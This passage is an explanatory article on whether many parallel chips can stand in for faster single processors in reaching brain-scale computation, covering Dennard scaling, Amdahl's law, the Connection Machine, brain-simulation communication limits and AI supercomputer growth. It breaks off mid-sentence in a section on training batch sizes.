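# Can parallel chips replace faster ones in reaching brain-scale computing, and how much would a dog's brain need?

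## What do faster chips, parallel chips and brain-scale computation mean?

Brain-scale computation means computing power about equal to that estimated for a particular brain, such as a mouse's, a dog's or a person's. Forecasters of machine intelligence have used it as a milestone since at least the 1990s. They estimate how many operations a brain carries out each second, then project the growth of computer hardware to find when it will match that number. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did this for the human brain in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997), assuming that processor speed doubles every eighteen months.

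That premise held for only about another seven years. In the mid-2000s, individual processors more or less stopped getting faster. Computers kept getting more powerful because manufacturers turned to parallel computing, which divides a task among processors that work at the same time. Whether this can substitute for faster processors depends a good deal on what "fast" means.

### Two senses of "fast"

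Suppose a supermarket cashier takes three minutes to ring up a full trolley. If the manager opens nine more tills, the shop serves ten times as many customers an hour, but each customer still spends three minutes at the till. Those three minutes are the shop's latency, the delay before one result is available. The number of customers served per hour is its throughput, the total work all the tills finish in a given time. Only a quicker cashier reduces latency, and that raises throughput too. As long as processors kept getting quicker, few people had to distinguish between the two.

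A processor's clock speed, the number of basic steps it takes each second, is the figure closest to the cashier's pace. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) put high-end processors at several billion cycles per second (several gigahertz). Clock speed is an imperfect guide even for one processor. IBM's Power 7 could complete six instructions per cycle at its peak, but processors of that class averaged slightly more than one on many programs. Fetching a number from main memory took most computers over a hundred cycles, during which the processor might be idle.

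Throughput in this field is usually measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. People often confuse FLOP, which is a quantity, with FLOP/s, which is a rate. *Transformative AI and Compute* compares the number of operations in a task to a distance, and the time the task takes depends on the vehicle. Adding chips raises the total rate but doesn't reduce latency. A thousand chips that each run at a trillion FLOP/s have a combined theoretical rate of a quadrillion FLOP/s, but each chip still takes just as long to deliver its next result.

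### Why single processors stopped speeding up

For decades, making transistors smaller also made them faster and cheaper to run. The engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues worked out why in 1974. Suppose a manufacturer shrinks every dimension of a transistor by a factor κ (typically about 1.4 per generation) and lowers the voltage by the same factor. Then κ² times as many transistors, about twice as many, fit on the same area of silicon, and each can switch κ times as often. Each switch also costs far less energy. The energy is proportional to the capacitance (roughly, how much charge the circuit has to move for a given voltage), which falls by κ, and to the square of the voltage, which falls by κ². The National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) has the whole product for the power that each unit of chip area draws:

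number of gates × capacitance × clock rate × voltage² = κ² × 1/κ × κ × 1/κ² = 1

Under what engineers call Dennard scaling, a chip gets twice as many gates (small circuits of a few transistors each), running 40 percent faster, on the same power. This is a large part of why individual processors improved about 10,000-fold between 1980 and 2000 without drawing much more electricity.

Leakage limits how far a chip's voltage can be lowered. A transistor is a switch, and when it is off, an energy barrier holds the electrons back. But heat gives the electrons a spread of energies, so a few always get over. The height of the barrier is the threshold voltage, which has to fall along with the supply voltage for the switch to stay fast. According to the National Research Council, leakage grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts taken off the threshold. By that rule, lowering the threshold from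 800 millivolts, where leakage was not a concern, to 300 would multiply the leakage by about 100,000. By the generation of chips with 90-nanometre features, leakage had begun to affect the power budget of the whole chip, and designers nearly stopped lowering the voltage. Chilling the chip reduces leakage, but usually not enough to justify the refrigeration.

Like voltage, the thickness of the insulating layer inside the transistor had a lower limit. The layer leaks badly once it is less than seven atoms thick, according to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026).

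If the voltage can't fall, the product above comes to κ² instead of 1. Each new generation of chips, run at the higher clock speed that its smaller transistors allow, would then draw about twice as much power from the same area as the last. Chips could not absorb that increase because their power was already approaching 130 watts, which the Council's committee treated as the physical limit for air cooling. Designers had pushed power up by raising clock speeds faster than Dennard's rules allowed. They did this by cutting the work done in each clock cycle, which shrank from 60–90 standard gate delays at the end of the 1980s to 12–25 in 2003–2004.

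As a result, growth in single-processor performance slowed abruptly. The National Research Council put it at a factor of about 100 per decade before 2004 and, counting its forecast to 2020, about 2 per decade afterwards. Those figures use clock rate as a proxy for performance, which makes the slowdown look somewhat sharper than it was, but direct measurements of performance show much the same pattern. Hennessy and Patterson (2018), in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, reported that single-core performance had improved by only 3 percent in the previous year, against 60 percent a year in the field's best period. Sources disagree on exactly when the change happened, partly because they date different events. The Council puts the break in growth around 2004, while Shape of Code puts the end of rising clock frequencies in 2007.

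### Where the extra transistors went

Transistors kept shrinking and multiplying, but designers used them differently. Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, date the change to 2005, when designers started adding cores (complete processors on one chip) rather than concentrating on the speed of each one.

Power is the main reason this made sense. Complex processors designed to run one stream of instructions as fast as possible use power inefficiently. After adjusting for improvements in transistors, Intel's Pentium 4 was about 6 times faster than its older i486 but used 23 times the power. For the power of one Pentium 4, a designer could therefore run 23 cores as simple as the i486, which together could do nearly four times the work. This estimate is calculated from the National Research Council's figures and assumes that the work divides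 evenly into 23 parts. Each core would still be about six times slower than the Pentium 4, so throughput (the total work done per second) rises, but so does latency (the time a task takes on one core).

Adding cores doesn't entirely escape the power problem. *Dark Silicon* warned that the failure of Dennard scaling might soon limit multicore chips too, and a companion article, *Power challenges may end the multicore era*, says each generation can have more cores only if they are slower, simpler or less heavily used. Accelerators, which are chips that do many arithmetic operations at once, are designed around this limit. The best-known kind, the graphics processor or GPU, began as a way to draw images for games. A screen has millions of pixels, most of which the chip can work out independently, so it doesn't matter if any one pixel takes a while, as long as the whole picture is ready for the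 next frame.

A single accelerator is already a parallel machine. Rubin, the GPU that Nvidia announced in January 2026, has 336 billion transistors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). That is about 22 times (arithmetic) the 15 billion that Rupp's *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* gives for an earlier Nvidia GPU, the GP100. Rubin is two pieces of silicon joined in one package, so the word "chip" is a little loose here. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference improvements* lists 224 multiprocessors in each GPU, with 896 units called Tensor Cores that multiply blocks of numbers, and 72 GPUs in a single rack. Nvidia's specification for a 100-megawatt site has 40,000 of these GPUs, or some 36 million Tensor Cores (arithmetic). The company now describes the data center, rather than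 the single server, as its unit of computing.

The processors in a parallel machine can also be in different buildings. Bostrom mentions a project of the late 1990s that aimed to get 10 trillion operations a second from a hundred thousand volunteers' computers, linked by the Internet and working whenever the screen saver came on. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 1.5 trillion. "Parallel" can therefore describe circuits a few millimetres apart or home computers on different continents. These systems differ most in the interconnect, the links that carry data between processors, because messages take longer over greater distances and a processor does no useful work while it waits for data.

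A machine's FLOP/s figure also depends on how precisely it represents each number. NVIDIA rates its 40,000-GPU site at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in a four-bit format for running finished AI models, but at 1.6 × 10²⁰ in 16-bit formats, a 12.5-fold difference on the same hardware. Whether a machine counts as brain-scale can therefore depend on the number format used to rate it.

### What Moore's law refers to

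Forecasts of brain-scale hardware usually rely on Moore's law, but people use the term in different ways. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. In popular use, the phrase came to mean that computers would get faster. Bostrom uses it in his main text to refer to processor speed, but he admits in an endnote that its meaning is unclear. People disagree about both the doubling time and what doubles. He preferred to define it in terms of computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar.

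Whether Moore's law was measured by transistor density or processor speed hardly mattered in 1997, because the two had risen together. By August 2000, Bostrom thought the choice might matter. IBM was then planning Blue Gene, a supercomputer that would get its power from massive parallelism rather than dramatically faster processors. He wrote in a postscript that the measures could diverge, and that what matters for a forecast is how much computing a given sum, such as $100 million, will buy. The measures diverged about four years later, when transistor counts kept growing at about the same rate but clock speeds did not. Claims that Moore's law ended in the mid-2000s and claims that it continued may therefore both be right, depending on the measure used.

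Computing per dollar seems the right measure for a forecaster, but a hundred million dollars' worth of processors amounts to one large computer only if a program can keep them all busy on the same task. Bostrom expected brain simulations to meet that condition easily, because brains are themselves highly parallel. Electricity can also make the measure less useful, because power and cooling take up a growing share of the bill if the energy for each operation falls more slowly than the price of the hardware.

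### Neurons, synapses and operation counts

A neuron is a cell that signals with brief electrical pulses, called spikes. A spike travels down the neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the connections through which one neuron influences another. There it makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire a spike of its own, by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. The receiving neuron combines the effects of spikes that arrive close together in time, and fires if the combined effect passes a threshold. Much of learning consists of changes in the strength of synapses.

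The brain has poor latency and enormous throughput. Bostrom assumed that signals cross an average synapse about a hundred times a second, which is tens of millions of times slower than a processor's clock, but a mammal's brain has a vast number of synapses all working at once. Estimates in FLOP/s treat each spike arriving at a synapse as a small piece of arithmetic that adds the synapse's strength to a running total. Multiplying the number of synapses by the rate of signals and the operations per signal gives a figure in operations per second. This figure estimates what a computer would have to do to stand in for the brain, not floating-point operations that neurons literally perform, so it depends on what the computer is expected to reproduce.

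One possibility is a simulation, a program that reproduces the activity of neurons and synapses at a chosen level of detail. Bostrom points out that simulating a single neuron can take any number of clock cycles, depending on how much of its chemistry is modeled. He thought very simple artificial neurons would probably be enough for intelligence, but conceded that nobody knew how much of the detail was essential.

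The other possibility is a functional equivalent, a program that does what a brain does without copying its neurons. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, with computer-vision programs that find the edges in a robot's camera image. Scaling this comparison up to the whole human brain gave a computing requirement a thousand times lower than Bostrom's estimate, which counted every synapse. But researchers have to know what a piece of brain does before they can write a more efficient replacement, and nobody knew this for most of the cortex. Bostrom accepted that the savings might therefore come too late to help, because researchers might not be able to build such replacements until they had already made a machine with human-level intelligence.

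Can many processors working together replace the faster single processor that never arrived? How much computation would they need to match a mammal's brain, such as a dog's? And if a machine did match that brain's operation count, should we expect it to be as intelligent as the animal?

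## Why might many slow processors replace one fast one?

People who think that many processors can stand in for one faster one usually point to the brain, which manages with components far slower than any chip. Written out in steps, their argument is:

- Brains think with slow parts.
- Work like the brain's divides well among processors that run at the same time.
- Anyone with enough money can buy moderately fast chips in large numbers and connect them.
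- So slower growth in the speed of each chip need not delay brain-scale computing.

Bostrom wrote in 1997 that because brain-like computation is so parallel, "it will suffice to produce a great number of moderately fast processors" and connect them. Hardly anyone disputes that neurons are slow, but it is less certain how well the work can be divided among many chips and who would pay for them.

### How slow neurons are

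A neuron can fire at most about 1,000 spikes a second, and even the fastest chemical synapses take about a millisecond to pass on a signal. The neurobiologist Liqun Luo gives these figures in Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (2018) and compares them with a personal computer that does 10 billion additions a second, about 10 million times faster than the brain's basic operations. According to Scientific American's *How Nerve Cells Communicate*, a neuron's output fibre can carry several hundred spikes a second but more often carries just a few.

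Luo's ratio slightly overstates how many more steps a computer can take one after another. Ten billion additions a second is more than the clock speed of an ordinary processor, so some of them must happen at the same time. But a chip that runs at several gigahertz still goes through several million cycles in the millisecond that a synapse needs. Luo also notes that some events in the brain can be quicker than a millisecond, such as those at electrical synapses and inside a neuron's dendrites (the branches that receive signals).

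In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used the slowness of neurons to draw a conclusion about how the brain must work. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. Suppose a neuron needs five milliseconds to respond to its inputs and pass a signal on. The longest chain of neural steps that fits into the half-second is then

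0.5 seconds ÷ 0.005 seconds = 100 steps

*Computing with structured connectionist networks*, a later paper by Feldman and colleagues, calls this the hundred-step rule. The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for the same tasks and were much less general. If the brain gets only a hundred steps in a row, it has to do an enormous amount of work at each one, so many neurons must work in parallel.

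The rule limits the number of steps that can happen in sequence, but not the total amount of work. Billions of neurons can take part in each step, and a single neuron may combine thousands of inputs in a complicated way, so one neural step could take a computer a great many operations. The rule also doesn't exclude feedback, in which signals loop back instead of only travelling forward through the brain. In face recognition, a neuron may provide most of its information about a face within a few tens of milliseconds. Treves, Rolls and Simmen (1997) analysed a model network in which neurons also signal to their neighbours, and their results suggested that even this is enough time for feedback.

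Slow, deliberate thinking, by contrast, may well need many neural steps in a row. Someone who spends an hour on a chess problem has time for about 720,000 of them (by calculation), but a three-gigahertz chip gets through that many cycles in about a quarter of a millisecond.

Because processors are faster than neurons, one processor can simulate many neurons in turn, as long as it updates them all before the next step is due. A programmer can always convert a parallel computation into a serial one if there is enough time, but the reverse may be impossible. Chips are therefore already fast enough to keep up with neurons, and making them faster would mainly reduce the number needed.

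That number is still large because the neuron's many synapses use up most of the advantage. On Bostrom's figures, a neuron has 5,000 synapses, each carrying 100 signals a second, or 500 signals per millisecond in total. A three-gigahertz processor runs three million cycles per millisecond. If it spent a hundred cycles fetching the data for each signal from main memory, it could keep up with only about 60 neurons (arithmetic). Good programs do much better by fetching data in blocks, but a brain has many neurons.

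### Hillis and the Connection Machine

Danny Hillis, who was working on AI at MIT around 1980, made the same comparison between neurons and transistors and decided to build a computer because of it. In Web of Stories' *Neurobiology and fast computing*, recorded in 2016, he recalls that the computers of the time were thousands of times too slow for what AI researchers wanted to do. Using more processors was the obvious remedy, but most people thought Amdahl's law ruled it out. Under this law, the steps of a task that must happen one after another limit how much extra processors can help. Experience seemed to confirm it, since engineers who combined six processors had not got six times the speed.

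Hillis replied that neurons take milliseconds to fire, so people must be able to recognize faces only because they have billions of them. He reasoned that even if Amdahl was right about computing in general, the computations needed for AI should suit a machine with many simple, connected parts.

In *The Connection Machine*, his doctoral thesis, Hillis (1985) estimated that the brain's 10¹⁰ neurons, each switching at most 1,000 times a second, could manage 10¹³ switching events a second. A large computer might have 10⁹ transistors, each able to switch 10⁹ times a second, for a total of 10¹⁸. The computer's total was 100,000 times higher, yet the fastest machines would have needed days to describe a picture in a sentence, which a person does almost without effort.

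Part of the trouble, he admitted, was that nobody fully understood how thinking works, but he also blamed the standard design of computers, which keeps the processor and memory apart. About 97 percent of the silicon in a large computer sat idle at any moment, most of it memory that the processor wasn't using. Bigger computers were worse, because engineers knew how to add memory but not how to enlarge the processor.

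Hillis proposed giving each small piece of memory its own processor. A picture of a thousand by a thousand points, for example, could have one processor for each point. To average every point's four neighbours, each processor passes its value right, left, up and then down, and adds up the values it receives. The machine does four million additions in the time normally needed for four.

Networks of ideas are less regular than pictures, but they can also be divided among processors. Suppose each processor holds one concept and is linked to the processors for related concepts, and the machine must find the shortest chain of links from concept A to concept B. It labels A with 0, A's neighbours with 1, their unlabelled neighbours with 2, and so on until a label reaches B. The number of rounds depends on the length of the chain, not on the number of concepts. In Hillis's example, with about a hundred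 random links per concept, almost any two concepts were within three links of each other. The hundred-step rule suggests that the brain does this kind of work, with a few steps in a row and a great deal happening in each.

Hillis called the brain an "existence proof" that this much parallelism was possible. The brain shows that some arrangement of slow parts can recognize a face, but a programmer still has to work out what that arrangement is. The brain also has wiring that no computer has. Luo estimates that the average mammalian neuron has about 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, compared with three connections in total for a transistor. Hillis knew that his examples worked only if the links between processors matched the structure of the problem, so he wanted a machine whose pattern of connections could change.

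He co-founded a company called Thinking Machines in 1983 to build it. Tucker and Robertson, in *Architecture and Applications of the Connection Machine*, describe the first model, the CM-1, which the company demonstrated at full size in November 1985 and put on sale the following April. It had 65,536 processors, sixteen to a chip, each with 4,096 bits of memory. The processors were extremely simple and worked on numbers one bit at a time, so adding two 32-bit numbers took about 24 microseconds. That works out to around 40,000 additions a second for each processor, but the whole machine did about two billion.

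If a program needed more processors than the machine had, each real processor did the work of several in turn. With a million pieces of data, each processor handled sixteen, at roughly a sixteenth of the speed. Moving data between processors was more of a problem. Sorting 65,536 numbers, which requires a lot of this movement, took about 30 milliseconds, long enough for every processor to do 1,250 additions (arithmetic).

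The next model, the CM-2 of 1987, kept the 65,536 simple processors but offered an optional floating-point accelerator, with one execution chip for every 32 processors. With these 2,048 chips, floating-point calculations ran more than 20 times faster than on the simple processors alone. That result fits Bostrom's "moderately fast processors" better than Hillis's original design, which used very slow ones.

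The Connection Machine worked, but not for the purpose Hillis intended. In Web of Stories' *Proving Amdahl's Law wrong*, he says that customers used it to look for oil and design airplanes. It was still thousands of times too slow for neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units loosely modelled on neurons. Graphics processors eventually provided the speed needed. In Thiel's *Danny Hillis interview* (2016), Hillis describes them as "basically little Connection Machines" and says that large collections of them ran neural networks thousands of times faster than his biggest machine.

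Hillis also came to think that Amdahl's law hadn't stopped him because programmers at Thinking Machines split up the data. As he explains in Web of Stories' *Connection Machine and MapReduce paradigm*, Amdahl had assumed that programmers would split a program into different tasks, and a program contains only a limited number of those. When the data is split up to count how many numbers in a huge list are greater than five, every processor tests its own numbers at the same time, and the machine then combines the results. People with bigger machines also brought bigger problems, so there was always enough data to keep the processors busy.

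He concluded that Amdahl's law "turned out not to be a law at all", which is too strong. The law concerns finishing the same task sooner, and his customers had changed the task. Brain-scale computing involves both kinds of problem. Going from a mouse's brain to a dog's changes the task, because the larger brain gives the extra processors more neurons to work on. Amdahl's law applies to running the same dog's brain ten times faster.

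### What a fixed sum buys

In 1997 Bostrom saw two ways to connect a large number of processors. A manufacturer could put them in the same box or link separate machines through a fast local network, and he expected the network option to become more attractive as networks improved. In a postscript of October 1998, he welcomed a new technique for stacking chips because it allowed more connections between them, and a shortage of connections had held back neural-network hardware.

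By August 2000 Bostrom had settled on forecasting how much computing a fixed sum buys. His examples show how quickly that could change. In 1997 the US government ordered a machine capable of 3 trillion operations a second for $94 million. By October 1998 it had ordered one capable of 10 trillion for $85 million, which works out to 3.7 times as much computing per dollar.

The main objection to relying on more chips is their cost. The $94 million machine was to be twice as fast as the best computer of December 1997, but doubling the speed by doubling the chips cost roughly twice as much. Bostrom concluded that "even massive extra funding" would bring only a very modest increase in computing power in the short term. Ten of the $94 million machines would have cost nearly a billion dollars. With speed doubling every eighteen months, as he assumed, the same tenfold gain would be available for $94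 million after about five years. Extra chips also add to the electricity bill.

Price also depends on how many people want the chip. *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* (Inc. Technology, 1995) reports that a research director at Thinking Machines argued for a more flexible machine, which could solve more problems and so attract more customers. He lost after a year-long dispute. Graphics processors had a large market in games long before AI researchers started using them, and that market probably helped parallel computing as much as any improvement in design.

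### How the largest machines grew

By the 2020s, companies were spending the kind of money that Bostrom had left out of account. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) gathered data on about 500 machines from 2019 to early 2025. They found that the performance of the leading ones had grown 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew about 1.6-fold a year (1.6 × 1.6 ≈ 2.5).

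The table gives their growth rates and figures for the leading machines at the start and end of the period. Summit belongs to Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States and Colossus to the AI company xAI. The figures per chip are each machine's total divided by its number of chips.

| | Growth per year | Summit, 2019 | Colossus, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s (16-bit) | 2.5× | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0 × 10²⁰ |
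| AI chips | 1.6× | 27,648 | 200,000 |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 1.6× | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| Power | 2.0× | 13 MW | 300 MW |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | 1.9× | $200 million | $7 billion |

Parallelism also contributed a lot to the half of the growth that came from better chips. Pilz and colleagues attribute the rapid improvement of AI chips partly to designers optimizing them to do many matrix operations at once. By comparison, the performance of the fastest conventional supercomputer, measured in 64-bit arithmetic, grew by a factor of only 1.45 a year between 1994 and 2023.

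These figures cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and performance means the advertised maximum, not work actually done. For training runs, in which an AI model learns from data, Pilz and colleagues assume that a machine achieves about 40 percent of its maximum. The largest company-owned machines had about ten times the performance needed for the largest known training runs, so their size doesn't show that anyone used all their chips on one task.

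Bostrom's preferred measure is computing per dollar, and its growth can be found by dividing the growth in performance by the growth in cost. It rose by a factor of about 1.3 a year, doubling roughly every two and a half years (arithmetic) instead of every eighteen months, as he had assumed. The performance of the largest machines still grew faster than his forecast required, because buyers nearly doubled their spending every year.

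Spending can also fall. In a passage Bostrom quotes, Hans Moravec recalls that AI researchers used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, but only $1 million machines in the 1970s and $100,000 minicomputers by the early 1980s. By the 1990s many were working on personal computers that cost a few thousand dollars. Computing got cheaper throughout, but budgets shrank just as fast, so the machines used in AI stayed at about a million instructions a second for several decades.

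Colossus cost about 75 times as much as the $94 million machine, before allowing for inflation. At 1997 prices, $7 billion would have bought about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or roughly half that after inflation (arithmetic). Either figure is above the 10¹⁴ that Moravec estimated for a human brain. If cost rose in proportion to the number of processors, and if they could all have worked together, a buyer with that much money could have reached his estimate with 1997 chips. Bostrom was right about what extra chips cost, but he didn't expect anyone to buy so many.

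### How long the spending can grow

Spending has risen much further since Colossus. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reported that the four companies planned to increase their capital spending by 77 percent, from $410 billion the year before. That total covers many data centers and other expenses, not a single machine. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, put the largest data center in operation, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. This is about three times the power of Colossus a year and a half earlier, which is slightly faster than doubling every year.

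Pilz and colleagues calculated that if the trends up to 2025 continued, the leading machine in 2030 would have two million chips. It would need $200 billion of hardware, roughly $90 billion more for the building, and 9 gigawatts of power, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. They thought manufacturers could probably supply the chips and companies could find the money, provided AI earned enough to justify it. Power looked harder to secure. They considered a 2-gigawatt machine likely to be feasible in 2028, but expected a 9-gigawatt one to have serious trouble getting permits and electrical equipment.

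If one site can't supply enough power, companies can spread a training run over several, as Google DeepMind and OpenAI have reportedly done. This takes the replacement of one processor with many a step further, but it requires longer links between processors. It also doesn't reduce the cost. If hardware spending on the leading machine kept growing 1.9-fold a year beyond 2030, by about 2032 it would equal the four companies' entire capital spending for 2026 (arithmetic).

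So growth at the recent pace might last until around 2030, but probably not much longer. After that, a machine with a fixed power supply would improve only as fast as chips and data centers became more efficient. Pilz and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves by a factor of 1.34 a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase in performance would take about eight years, compared with two and a half when spending was rising rapidly (arithmetic). Slow progress in chips would therefore delay computing on the scale of any brain still out of reach by then.

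## What limits the gain from adding more processors?

Some steps of a task have to happen one after another, and adding chips doesn't shorten them. Messages between chips also take time, and adding chips often makes this communication slower.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Suppose one processor needs 100 hours for a task, and 99 of those hours are spent on work that can be divided evenly among any number of processors. The steps in the remaining hour have to happen in order. With 1,000 processors, the divisible work takes about six minutes, but the serial steps still take an hour. The whole task takes 1.099 hours, so it runs about 91 times faster than on one processor. With a million processors, it would still take just over an hour.

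Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, generalizes this. Call the divisible share of the task p and the number of processors N. If one processor takes one unit of time, N processors take 1 − p for the serial steps and p/N for everything else, so the speedup is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

As N grows, p/N shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p), which is 100 when p is 99 percent. The first 100 processors make the task about 50 times faster, and the next 900 only raise that to 91.

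John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people with bigger machines usually take on bigger problems, as Hillis's customers did. He started from the parallel machine instead of the single processor. Suppose N processors finish a task in one unit of time, and they spend a share p of that time all working at once. A single processor would need 1 − p for the serial steps and pN for the rest, so the speedup is

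S = (1 − p) + pN = N − (1 − p)(N − 1)

With 1,000 processors and p at 99 percent, this comes to about 990.

The formulas define p differently, which is why they seem to contradict each other. Amdahl's p is a share of the single processor's time, and Gustafson's is a share of the parallel machine's time. If serial steps take up 1 percent of the time on 1,000 processors, they would take up only about 0.001 percent on one processor, because everything else would take much longer. Amdahl's law with that serial fraction also gives a speedup of 990. Gustafson argued that the serial fraction tends to shrink as the problem grows.

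Gustafson's law applies to simulating a larger brain on a larger machine (weak scaling), while Amdahl's law applies to simulating the same brain faster (strong scaling). Gustafson's law assumes that coordinating the processors doesn't take longer as their number grows, which may not be true of a brain simulation.

### Dividing a brain among processors

Most large simulations run on a cluster, a group of computers connected by a fast network. The program must first divide the neurons among these computers. According to *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025), the simulator NEST assigns them to the computers in rotation. This balances the work well if the neurons are about equally active and have similar connections.

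The simulation then repeats a cycle that *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) describes:

1. Each computer sends the spikes that its neurons have fired since the last exchange to the computers that hold the receiving neurons.
2. Each computer delivers the spikes it has received to the right neurons. Some signals take longer than others to cross the brain, so it keeps each spike in a buffer until the spike is due.
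3. Each computer updates its own neurons and works out which of them fire.

Then the computers exchange spikes again. In the simplest version, every computer waits for all the spikes to arrive before starting the next round. *Distributed simulation of polychronous and plastic spiking neural networks* (2013) used this approach and carried out each exchange in two steps. The processes first sent each other the number of spikes to expect, and then only those with spikes to send opened a connection.

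The cycle works because a spike takes about a millisecond to affect the next neuron, so each computer can safely work alone for that much simulated time. The interval depends on the shortest delay in the model. A companion paper on the use of fast memory, also called *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021), notes that some models have delays about ten times shorter and therefore need ten times as many exchanges. They don't deliver more spikes, so the extra time comes from the latency of each exchange rather than the amount of data.

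The shortest signal delays in a brain are between neighbouring neurons. If a program scatters these neurons over the whole cluster, every computer has to exchange spikes often enough to match those delays. A program that keeps neighbours together could let computers simulating distant regions exchange spikes less often, because signals between those regions take longer.

In large networks, communication can take more time than updating the neurons. In the tests reported in *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck*, communication was starting to dominate the running time, and latency between computers looked like the next obstacle. This also hurts weak scaling, although a larger machine can still run a larger brain.

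### The time available for each exchange

A real-time simulation has one millisecond per cycle to exchange data and do everything else. Networks are much faster than that. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives about 1 microsecond for a single message over InfiniBand, a low-latency network used in supercomputers, and about 10 microseconds for eight GPUs in one machine to combine their results.

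Suppose an exchange of spikes takes 10 microseconds. The table (arithmetic) shows what happens as the simulation gets faster.

| Speed, compared with real time | Time for each cycle | Share taken by the exchange | Clock cycles at 3 gigahertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1 millisecond | 1% | 3,000,000 |
| 10× | 100 microseconds | 10% | 300,000 |
| 100× | 10 microseconds | 100% | 30,000 |
| 1,000× | 1 microsecond | more than all of it | 3,000 |
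| 10,000× | 0.1 microseconds | more than all of it | 300 |

This is Amdahl's law with a serial fraction of 1 percent. In a machine that just keeps up with real time, exchanging spikes takes 10 microseconds of each millisecond, and the other 990 go to work that more processors could share. Adding processors therefore can't make it more than 100 times faster. At 1,000 times real time, each simulated millisecond would have to finish in one microsecond, and a single InfiniBand message would take all of that, leaving no time to deliver spikes or update neurons. Thousands of computers probably need more than 10 microseconds to exchange spikes, so the practical limit for a large brain is likely to be below 100 times real time.

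*Limits to high-speed simulations of spiking neural networks using general-purpose computers* also identified communication and the delivery of spikes as the main obstacles to running medium-sized networks faster. Ordinary hardware could run them in real time, but running them much faster, as researchers who study learning would like to do, would take special hardware with low latency. *How Amdahl's Law limits the performance of large artificial neural networks* compares the millisecond step to a clock period. A processor that can carry out an instruction every nanosecond advances its hundred or so neurons only once a millisecond, and much of its capacity is wasted.

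Engineers have built such hardware. *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions* describes SpiNNaker, which has up to a million simple processors and a network designed for spikes, and BrainScaleS, which replaces digital processors with analog circuits that behave like neurons. These designs can change the numbers in the table, but spikes still have to travel between parts of the machine.

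### Could human-quality thought run 10,000 times faster?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that machines could think far faster than people. They point out that transistors switch billions of times a second, whereas even an unusually fast neuron spikes only about a hundred times. Allowing 1,000 transistor operations for each spike, they conclude that "human-quality thinking" could run 10,000 times faster, even on modern hardware. The calculation appears to be

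1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000

Some critics objected that 1,000 transistor operations is far too few to update a neuron. A circuit that multiplies two numbers contains thousands of transistors, and a neuron may combine thousands of inputs before it fires. Defenders of the passage replied that this confuses the amount of work with the number of sequential steps. Transistors can all switch at the same time, so extra arithmetic requires more transistors but not necessarily more time. If "operations" means clock cycles, then 1,000 may well be enough.

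The defenders seem right about this, but the calculation also leaves out the time signals take to get from one processor to another. If processors exchange signals once per simulated millisecond, a brain simulation running at 10,000 times real time has 0.1 microseconds for each exchange, a tenth of the time InfiniBand needs for one message. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, so a better network wouldn't be enough if the processors filled a large building. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figures also imply that an Nvidia H100, the GPU they use as their main example, could read only about 335 kilobytes from its main memory in 0.1 microseconds. The book's figure of a hundred spikes a second suggests a longer step of ten milliseconds, but even that would leave only one microsecond per exchange. A cluster of today's chips therefore can't simulate a human brain neuron by neuron at anything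 like this speed.

Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that they meant the quality of the thinking, not a copy of the neurons. A program that is functionally equivalent to a brain might not need to exchange signals every simulated millisecond. But then we could no longer use the speed of neurons to work out how many steps the program takes. It might need fewer steps than the brain or many more, so the figure of 10,000 would be a guess.

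Other critics think it makes more sense to compare throughput. Throughput is a better guide to how much thinking a machine can do in total, such as how many copies of a program it can run at once. It doesn't show how soon any one copy will finish a thought, because that depends on latency. A machine may well think much faster than a person, but working out how much faster requires counting the serial steps in an actual program and finding out how long each takes, which is possible for today's AI systems.

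### Why training can't use unlimited chips

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Each of the network's layers multiplies its inputs by large tables of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program runs a batch of text through the network, uses the gradient to work out which small change to each parameter would improve the predictions, and makes those changes.

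Different chips can process different parts of a batch at the same time, but training steps must run one after another because each starts from the parameters the last one produced. Larger batches seem like the obvious way to use more chips, because a program that learns more from each step should need fewer steps.

This works only up to a point. A batch gives an estimate of the best direction to move in, much as an opinion poll gives an estimate of how people will vote. Polling more people helps a great deal at first and very little once the result is accurate. In a formula that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph take from McCandlish and colleagues (2018), the improvement from one step is

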